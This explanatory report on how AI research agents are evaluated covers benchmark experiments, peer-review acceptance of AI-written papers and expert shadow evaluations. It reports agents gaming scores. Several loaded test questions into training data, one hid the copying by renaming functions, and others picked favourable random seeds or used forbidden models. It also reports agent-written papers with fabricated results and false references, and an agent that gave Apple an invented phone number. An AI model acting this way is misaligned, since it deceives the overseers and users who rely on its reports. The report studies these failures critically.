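Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, shared their findings on a forum, and cost about $18,000.

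That is a large gain on a real research question, but the agents had several advantages over the human researchers. The researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent their own, had several times as many working hours, and could start from the human baselines. People had also given each agent a different direction to explore. Without those assignments, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and their final score was lower. Agents also did worse when detailed instructions fixed their sequence of steps than when they were free to run a small test before committing to a full experiment. AutoTrainess suggests the opposite, so the right amount of structure probably depends on the task and the model.

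### Raising the score the wrong way

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment also found ways to score well that none of the researchers had predicted. They never saw the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. An agent could therefore change a single answer and see whether the score went up. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a coding version of the task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without using the weak teacher or the strong student. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

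Some false gains are harder to call cheating. Training results vary with the random seed, so an agent that trains the same worthless method 20 times with different seeds and keeps the best result will, on average, score almost two standard deviations above the method's true average. One of Anthropic's agents did this repeatedly, using each lucky model to train the next generation.

In PostTrainBench, the AI judge flagged 23 cases of agents using forbidden data or models. Several agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. Opus 4.6 copied some of the questions into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names in a way that hid the copying. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, got bad results for hours, and then generated data with them anyway. The testers suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's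 context by then.

Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating because Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations (12 in 84 runs). This evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

Better rules can block many of these routes. Prime Intellect accepts a record only after eight training runs from fixed starting points, with an average error low enough that a recipe would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. An AI monitor checked the runs every hour, and Prime Intellect switched it off after hundreds of its reports found no cheating. But the company wrote these rules after agents in earlier runs abused looser ones. Testers of a new task may not know which rules they need until an agent has gamed the scoring.

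### Occasional success and little novelty

Even a score earned without cheating gives little information about how the agent reached it or whether it could do so again. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions by running seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs in total. The tasks allow between 2 and 12 hours and include developing models, speeding up software and solving puzzles. As in RE-Bench, each task has a weak starting solution and an expert reference.

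Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739 out of 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 when counting each model's best of three runs, so weaker models can often reach good solutions but do so less reliably.

Li and colleagues also used the results recorded during each run to score three parts of the process: how quickly an agent finds a strong direction, how reliably its changes run, and how well it keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 was better at producing working changes (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini was better at keeping its gains (0.920 against 0.858). A developer would need to fix different things in each. On model development tasks, which are the closest to AI research, agents almost always produced something that ran but were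 at their worst at keeping their gains. The score for finding directions deserves more caution because it is computed from the best result so far, so a good idea can score poorly if the agent codes it badly.

AI judges reviewed the best run for each model and task and found a new approach in only 3 of 252 solutions. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents resemble engineering optimizers more than autonomous researchers. But there is no comparable figure for humans, and in *TasteVal* the human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Tasks that last a few hours and have a clear score may favour known techniques, whether humans or agents do them.

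*ResearchGym* requires more originality. Its five tasks come from award-winning 2025 papers, with each paper's method removed. An agent running GPT-5 beat the given baselines in only 1 of 15 runs, but that run, on a task about explaining time-series predictions, also beat the published method. The other runs failed for reasons such as impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run in their developers' scaffolds, also succeeded rarely and failed often. All three models are now at least two generations old.

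An agent that succeeds in one run out of 15 is more useful when scoring is automatic, because a program can pick out the successful run. If each run had a 1 in 15 chance, 34 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. At the $10 to $20 per run that *ResearchGym* lists, they would cost a few hundred dollars in model fees. In practice the chance must differ between tasks, and GPT-5 might never succeed on some of the five. Still, when a program can recognise success, the main drawback of unreliability is the cost of extra runs. For an open-ended question, an expert might have to read all 34 results.

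### Gains that disappear elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested whether their agents' ideas worked on data the agents had not used to develop them. They applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the guesses the strong model made without training, which were much weaker there.

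Wen and colleagues gave a third method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, a harder test by using it to train Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they elicited the model's own judgements poorly, so the idea may still have some value. So far, the gain has held up on small models but not in the setting where Anthropic would use the method.

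Ordinary software shows a similar gap between passing an automatic test and being useful. In METR's 2025 study of two open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready for a project to accept.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours per task, so an unacceptable submission could still save time. The sample of four is tiny, the agent used a basic scaffold, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

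In a larger follow-up study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, The Decoder reports. According to METR, maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, even after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. Still, a 60% score on such a benchmark doesn't mean that 60% of the work is done.

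### Choosing the number

In all of these experiments, people chose the metric before the agents began, and choosing a metric can take as much judgement as improving it. Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun counts training steps but doesn't limit time, so a recipe could break the record with fewer, slower steps and still raise a company's electricity bill. In the web-page project, a test set full of repetitive pages would have favoured the wrong model, and an agent whose only goal was to lower the error would have had no reason to point this out.

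Wen and colleagues worked hard to build datasets without shortcuts, but agents still found some in mathematics and coding. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of safety research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Other researchers had already worked out how to score those problems, and a model can improve on such a benchmark without becoming more honest in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

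People in AI development spend much of their time improving metrics that someone else chose. They try to make training cheaper, a program faster or a model better at a particular skill. In the time-based speedrun, 82 recorded improvements cut training from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder, or roughly 4% per improvement. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. An agent that can test ideas day and night is useful here even if it never invents anything, and it can leave researchers more time for questions that have no score. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that the methods its agents found would work in real model training. Whether such gains speed up the field depends on how many of them carry over to real training and how much of a company's research can be measured by a metric.

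## What does acceptance by peer reviewers show?

Scientific conferences judge research without a fixed metric. A few researchers in the field score each paper, and the organisers use the reviews to decide what to accept. To use peer review as an evaluation, developers have an AI agent carry out a project and write a paper, which they submit alongside papers by people. The reviewers don't know which papers came from an agent. The agent can choose its own question, and it can get credit for a useful negative result, which a fixed-metric task rarely allows.

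Papers from two AI systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi, have passed peer review. This is evidence that an agent can produce work experts consider worth presenting. How much more it shows depends on how many papers the developers tried and what the reviewers checked.

### One paper out of three

The company Sakana AI and several university researchers built The AI Scientist to take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The first version needed people to write starter code for each topic, but the second writes its own. It runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, tries to repair those that crash and develops the most promising ones further (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*).

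The team submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focuses on negative and unexpected results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the team's papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold and roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold.

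The workshop never published the successful paper, because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed peer review. The workshop also never made a final decision on it. Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) that the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

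The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Other tracks can have even lower standards than the workshop. Sakana AI reports that another group's partly AI-written papers got into the same conference's track for very short papers, even though reviewers had on average recommended rejecting them.

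The workshop's interest in negative results probably helped too. The accepted paper tested a technique that was supposed to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't. An agent whose ideas often fail has a better chance of acceptance at a workshop like this, though Sakana AI reasonably argues that science needs somewhere to publish negative results.

### What people selected

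Nobody edited the paper's code, results or text, but people chose which papers the reviewers saw. The system proposed about 40 ideas, half of them after the team changed its instructions to encourage practical applications. The team picked three ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. A preprint of the later journal article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), credits team members with reading "many AI-generated papers" to make the selection. The team also checked whether the code ran and did what the paper claimed.

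Lu and colleagues note that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, but among others and at a higher total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare the team to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. Both points are fair, but no program could pick out the good papers, so experienced researchers had to read them and inspect the code. The result therefore reflects the work of both the system and those researchers. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes, and left how often it can do so for later study.

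### A paper at a main conference

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard. One of its papers appears in the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. ACL 2025 received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%.

Intology's announcement, quoted in the LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper*, describes Zochi as the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of this rank. "Independently" needs qualifying, because Kirgis and colleagues list human involvement in preparing the manuscript, in internal review and in the rebuttal, though elsewhere in the paper they mention only the manuscript. The rebuttal matters most here, because a good answer to reviewers' objections can change a hesitant reviewer's mind.

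### How many submissions did it take?

Suppose a developer submits $n$ papers and each has the same independent chance $p$ of acceptance. The chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance per paper | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions | 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

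If a workshop accepts 70% of submissions, at least one of three typical papers will be accepted 97% of the time, and on average about two will be. One critic, quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, asked whether a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three accepted at such a venue. With three typical papers, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time. The AI Scientist-v2 may well have been below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to tell.

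Weak papers can also succeed if there are enough of them. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, generated 117 papers for about $9 each, so 20 would cost around $180. The 88% is somewhat too high because it assumes that each paper's chance is independent. Papers from one system tend to share weaknesses, and reviewers may reject all 20 if they have the same fatal flaw.

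Developers therefore need to report the number of submissions. One acceptance in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (the 95% interval). One acceptance in 20 puts the rate below about 25%, so the system is clearly unreliable. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell these cases apart. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about blind review in general. The AI Scientist team did report its three submissions and says it tried no other venue. Papers that a developer discards before submission also matter, because this selection raises the chance that each remaining paper will pass.

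### Would other reviewers have agreed?

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

The second figure follows from the first. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25. Each disagreement is a paper that one committee accepted and the other rejected, so each committee accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, about half of its 25. If both committees had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37 or 38 papers. Reviews do contain information about quality, but one acceptance is a noisy measurement of it.

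Rejections are noisy too, so the two unsuccessful workshop papers don't prove much either. Human authors routinely resubmit rejected papers, and a developer who does the same isn't cheating. But to compare an agent with people, we would need to know how many attempts each made.

Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer partly because human reviewing is hard to do at scale. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. The human committees at NeurIPS 2021 also scored 66% when measured against each other, but the AI reviewer and the committees erred in opposite directions, one more toward accepting papers and the other more toward rejecting them.

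| | Human committee | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Would reject a paper that was accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Would accept a paper that was rejected | 17% | 52% |

The papers came from different conferences, so the comparison is approximate. Still, an AI reviewer with these error rates would accept about three times as many weak papers as a human committee, and if most agent-written papers are weak, its equal overall score does little to offset that.

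### What reviewers don't see

A conference reviewer has a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to check every line. When the AI Scientist team examined the code behind its successful paper, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. That is a serious problem for a paper about generalising to new examples, because a model can do well on examples it has seen by memorising them.

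Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. One reviewer wrote that the technique acted on the network's hidden states (its internal memory), but the code applied it to the representation of the inputs. The team had noticed that the paper's wording could lead to this mistake. The other reviewer recommended acceptance but chose a confidence rating that means they may well have misunderstood central parts of the paper.

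Polished writing can hide worse faults, such as the fabricated results reported in MLR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues measured how common such faults are by letting reviewers see the files behind papers written by three agents: Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and K2.5 in Kimi Code. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, choosing the ideas and running the experiments itself.

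An AI tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored each paper from its manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the study's authors compared each paper's claims with its files and checked its references. No outside human reviewers took part.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
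| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When given only the manuscript, the same tool barely distinguished papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. It gave 100 accepted papers an average of 5.59 and 100 rejected papers an average of 5.34, a gap of 0.25, while human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart. Claude Code's score fell between the tool's two averages, so its papers looked about as good as people's, but this is weak evidence that they were.

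Access to the files made the problems easier to find. One Claude Code paper about compilers reported results on 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20. Kimi Code wrote the benchmark results for one paper directly into its program, then added random variation to make them look like separate runs. Codex rarely invented anything but often ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. More computing power didn't fix this. Codex's average score fell slightly when Zhang and colleagues repeated its GPU projects on eight H100s instead of one less powerful GPU.

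### Did none of the 117 papers reach the bar?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the papers met the standard of a leading venue. In the reviews that included code and logs, acceptance required a score of 8, and the highest average for any paper was 6.

That bar may be too high. Human reviewers had given the accepted ICLR papers in the study an average of only 6.54. Two of the three AI reviewers never gave any of the 117 papers more than a 6. The human papers didn't go through this kind of review, so we don't know how many would have passed. Zhang and colleagues treat a 6 on the manuscript-only scale as the ICLR threshold, and 8 of Claude Code's 39 papers reached it.

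The mismatches between papers and files are stronger evidence than the zero acceptances, because no venue should accept a paper with invented results, whatever its standards. For Codex, whose papers mostly matched their files, the verdict depends more on how much evidence a leading venue requires. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the fabrication rates in particular may be out of date.

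### Why use peer review at all?

Lu and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the fairest test of an AI scientist. There is a good case for this because the reviewers come from outside the developer's company, don't know which papers an agent wrote, and apply the same standards to human work. By contrast, the authors who grade shadow evaluations know that an agent wrote the paper.

Many of the weaknesses of peer review also affect human papers, so they matter less when comparing agents' papers with human ones. Luck in reviewers' decisions also averages out over enough submissions. Suppose a developer submitted 100 unselected papers by an agent to a conference that accepts 30% of human work. If the agent's papers were as good as the human ones, its acceptance rate would usually be within about nine percentage points of 30%, so an agent whose true rate was 10% would be easy to distinguish.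 The comparison wouldn't detect fabricated results unless the reviewers also inspected the code.

Submitting 100 papers with three reviews each would require 300 reviews from volunteers who already have too many papers to read. Sakana AI submitted only three papers because it didn't want to overburden the workshop's reviewers. A reliable test would need more submissions than most conferences could reasonably take.

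A developer can instead have fewer results checked more thoroughly. *CodeScientist* (2025) presents a system that ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 claimed discoveries. After outside reviews, code inspection and replication attempts, 6 of the 19 counted as at least minimally sound and incrementally new. A success rate of about a third gives a prospective user a much better idea of what to expect from the next claimed discovery than a first accepted paper does.

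## What do experts find when agents take on their unpublished question?

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers who wrote an unpublished paper review an agent's answer to the same question as they would a conference submission. They are well placed to check the answer because they have often spent months on the question themselves. The paper's findings aren't online, so the agent can't look them up or have learned them in training. The setup also resembles how automation happens in many forecasts, where researchers hand whole projects to agents and judge whether the results are useful.

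In the first two shadow evaluations, the authors rejected both papers. The agents did almost all of the engineering without help, and their opening ideas were good, but they made poor decisions about what to do when those ideas had problems.

### Few tasks, studied closely

Shadow evaluations are a type of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. These tests use only one or a few tasks, each of which would take a person days or weeks. The agent works with live services rather than in a closed test environment. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and the testers judge the agent mainly by reading its logs. A test can lack one or two of these features and still count as an open-world evaluation.

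Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Developers can train a model for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may exaggerate the model's ability on other tasks. But an agent may fail a benchmark task because a CAPTCHA blocked it. Testers who run only one task can help the agent past such obstacles and give it a large budget, so they can see the best it can do.

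Their own first test was to have an agent get an iPhone app into Apple's App Store. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, built and submitted a simple breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes for $25. It then spent about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent needed avoidable help only once, when it lost track of its login details. The logs also showed that it had given Apple an invented phone number, which nobody would have learned from the app's acceptance alone.

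Other groups can't easily repeat these tests, and a few runs aren't enough to rank models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that testers state which ability they are measuring, record every human intervention, and publish the logs and costs. A single success shows that an agent can do something, but an agent that fails once might still succeed on the next attempt or in a better scaffold.

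### Two questions about AI models

The first question came from a team that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to know whether a language model's persona, a stable pattern in how it behaves, breaks down into traits that researchers can measure and control through the model's weights. One approach is to train a copy of the model to be more cheerful, for example, then subtract the original weights from the new ones and use the difference as a direction for "cheerful". The agent had to find a method of this kind, test whether the traits were independent, and check whether they affected behaviour it hadn't trained for.

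The second, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital might give such a model the records and diagnoses of past patients and ask it to diagnose new ones. If the new patients differ from the old, the model's accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. Some differences are harmless, though, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at all of them. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when accuracy had dropped enough to matter, without knowing the correct diagnoses for the new patients. Its method also had to use something specific to this type of model.

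The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set budgets they thought were sufficient. Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw with $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for GPUs and a 120-hour deadline. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form from the NeurIPS conference.

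People stepped in three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions, and they extended the deadline by 24 hours, to six days, after both agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". They also asked for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were nearly incomprehensible.

### What the authors thought of the papers

Africa reviewed the personas paper and Nguyen the one on tabular models, both using the NeurIPS criteria.

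| | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa found the choice of traits, measures and data hard to justify. The agent had picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", and mostly measured them by counting words typical of each. That is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. The paper also conceded that changing weights worked no better than an existing method when both had the same capacity, which left its purpose unclear.

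The tabular paper claimed that signals from inside the model offer no advantage in detecting harmful changes. The agent had tried only a handful, and Nguyen called generalizing from them "a huge leap". The paper instead proposed a test that works with any model, which Nguyen thought was either an existing method or part of one. The test beat two published detectors on artificial changes in the data, but its score (on a scale where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.76 to 0.60 when the changes were real.

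Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. Africa considered one finding significant: a model can learn the style of misaligned answers without giving misaligned answers more broadly. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent had rejected don't work, so the agent may have been right about those signals and wrong mainly in what it concluded from them.

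The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and compiled complete papers, and the OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error. That is much better than in *Into the Unknown*, where 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

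### One run from start to finish

The logs of the tabular run show how a competent start led to a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents settle on an approach too early in pilot runs, so they told this one not to start writing for 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that it had explored enough. The agent considered six approaches, starting with the most ambitious, and rejected them all within 14 hours, after tests that used real data sets but only artificial changes to them. It then decided, 40 hours earlier than its own plan allowed, to write a paper about the negative result.

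The agent had more than 100 hours left, which it spent improving the negative result without ever trying a fundamentally different approach. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it found the cause and fixed it. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in another "Weak Reject". A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept its conclusion.

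The agent declared the work finished with three and a half hours left. The testers then gave it another day, and it submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still recommended rejection, and 59% of the budget for model fees was unspent.

The personas run took a similar course. The agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods but stopped after five hours, when the first method showed some basic positive results. Late in the run, a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim. The agent did use the extra day to try something new, a nine-hour test on three GPUs, but when the test failed, it recorded the negative result and stopped.

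### Five ways of failing

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures, one of which is poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents treated small, artificial or hand-picked data as enough to reject an idea or support a claim. Their AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. They added caveats and claimed less, whereas a researcher whose experiment is too weak might design a stronger one or look at the question differently. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

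A researcher without a new idea can still abandon a failing approach and return to exploring. The agents did this with individual experiments but not with the project as a whole. They could have started a helper agent with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely used helpers this way, even though they routinely used them for other jobs.

The fourth failure is that the agents underused their resources. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000, although the agents could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The problem also occurs in work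 other than research papers. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early.

Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. Each had paid access to one review by refine.ink, the strongest of the reviewing tools, but one agent never used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS can reject a submission without review for that. A scaffold has to condense the record of a long run to fit the model's limited context, and the agent can then stop following rules it was given on the first day.

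### Good criticism, little response

Surprisingly, the agents' logs already contained much of the experts' criticism. Nguyen objected to the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim, and the agent's AI reviewer had already written that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Africa complained that the traits were "hand-picked", the same word the AI reviewer had used.

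But the serious objections were in a long list with minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents also gave too much weight to praise. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts while the other reviewers were far more critical, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, this tool barely distinguished accepted from rejected conference papers.

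If AI systems can recognise poor research better than they can produce good research, developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. To check whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad, someone would have to give it good papers on the same questions.

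### A second model spends its money too fast

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, and gave it a new AI review each time.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Again the experiments were too small, the contribution wasn't new and the result was negative. The one clear improvement was that the agent found and used a data set with a real change in it.

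Kirgis and colleagues say the GPT-5.6 Sol run reproduced nearly all of the failures, but some had different causes. The Opus agents ran small experiments despite having plenty of money, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so partly because it was running out. A scaffold that set aside part of the budget for the final experiments might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so only the testers and an AI reviewer judged GPT-5.6 Sol's paper.

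### What can two failures establish?

If the two questions are independent draws from some larger set of research questions, and the agent succeeds on each with probability $p$, it fails both with probability $(1-p)^2$. The usual one-sided 95% limit is the highest $p$ for which this is at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^2 \geq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \leq 1-\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.78.$$

So the count alone is compatible with an agent that succeeds on three questions out of four. Bringing the limit below 30% would take nine failures in a row, and bringing it below 10% would take 29. The pilots and the GPT-5.6 Sol run add little evidence because they used the same two questions. Kirgis and colleagues also chose the questions rather than drawing them at random, so even a tighter limit would apply only to similar questions.

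Two failures also do little to show which forecast was right. Before the main runs, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept. The median estimate was 30%, but two coauthors said 10% or less and one said 95%. An agent with a 30% chance per paper fails twice 49% of the time, and one with a 5% chance does so 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now put about 65% on the lower one.

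The logs are stronger evidence than the count. An agent can fail because of one unlucky experiment, but the tabular agent received ten unfavourable reviews and responded to each in much the same way. Both runs also showed quick rejection followed by long polishing. These repeated decisions aren't independent and don't yield a success rate, but they make bad luck an unlikely explanation and suggest that another attempt with the same model and scaffold would probably go the same way.

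The evidence about engineering is even stronger, because the agents succeeded at it. Nine of the eleven coauthors who predicted what the logs would show expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen on either research question.

However, reading logs leaves room for interpretation. It also took the core team over a hundred hours, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan presented the study. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even imperfect log analysis provides a valuable signal at reasonable cost. Publishing the logs lets others check the interpretation, but the tabular paper wasn't public when the study came out, so Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and the detailed logs of that run.

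### Could the test have caused the failures?

The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have affected their reviews. Africa, for example, remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review. The agent had never seen that paper and did not have to make the same point. The reviewers also coauthored the shadow study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, cowrote the original tabular paper.

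Bias could well explain a score of 1 instead of 2 or 3, but it is less likely to explain the rejections. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, also rejected both papers. Another expert can check whether the measures are circular, the methods are borrowed and the claims go beyond the experiments. But each paper had only one expert score, and peer reviewers often disagree, so the exact scores should carry little weight.

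Another problem was that the instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. This may have pushed the tabular agent towards its negative result. The requirement also makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, since they admitted in their completion reports that their own reviewer still recommended rejection. An option to abstain would have let them report the outcome more honestly, but abstaining wouldn't have answered the research question, and they had the time and money to try something else.

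When asked in advance whether a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure, three of the twelve coauthors said yes and eight said maybe. A stronger scaffold would easily fix some of the faults. For example, a program can enforce a page limit, hold back part of the budget or submit a draft to refine.ink. The agents also lost some of their working memory when OpenClaw crashed, but this happened 14 times in the tabular run and five times in the personas run without an obvious difference in the results.

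Judgement is harder to build into a scaffold, but a scaffold could at least force a restart, for example by giving the question to a fresh agent after three bad reviews. Nobody has reported trying this on these questions. Kirgis and colleagues did ask a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the logs of the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had done.

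The core team also has a stake in the result. Some of its members are known for arguing that runaway AI progress through self-improvement isn't imminent, and they chose the questions, designed the scaffold and led the analysis. They disclosed this, collected forecasts in advance and worked with people who hold other views. AI as Normal Technology says they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for future tests. That would be a stronger safeguard because sceptics of their position would help design the test.

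Their views could most influence the explanation of the failures. The core team describes a lack of creativity and judgement, while some coauthors see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent becomes attached to an early conclusion and can't make proper use of evidence against it. A fresh agent that hasn't seen the earlier work might solve much of the problem if agents get locked in, but it would soon get stuck too if they lack ideas for what to try next. The two runs never restarted, so it isn't possible to tell from their logs which explanation is right.

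### Replies and later evidence

Cong Lu, who co-created The AI Scientist, praised the study but told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails. He thought a more restrictive scaffold, similar to his own system's, would easily solve some of the problems, according to a Chinese translation of the article, Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Lu now works at the company Recursive Superintelligence, so he also has a stake in the debate. Anyone who can find willing authors can test his prediction by running another scaffold on a new unpublished question.

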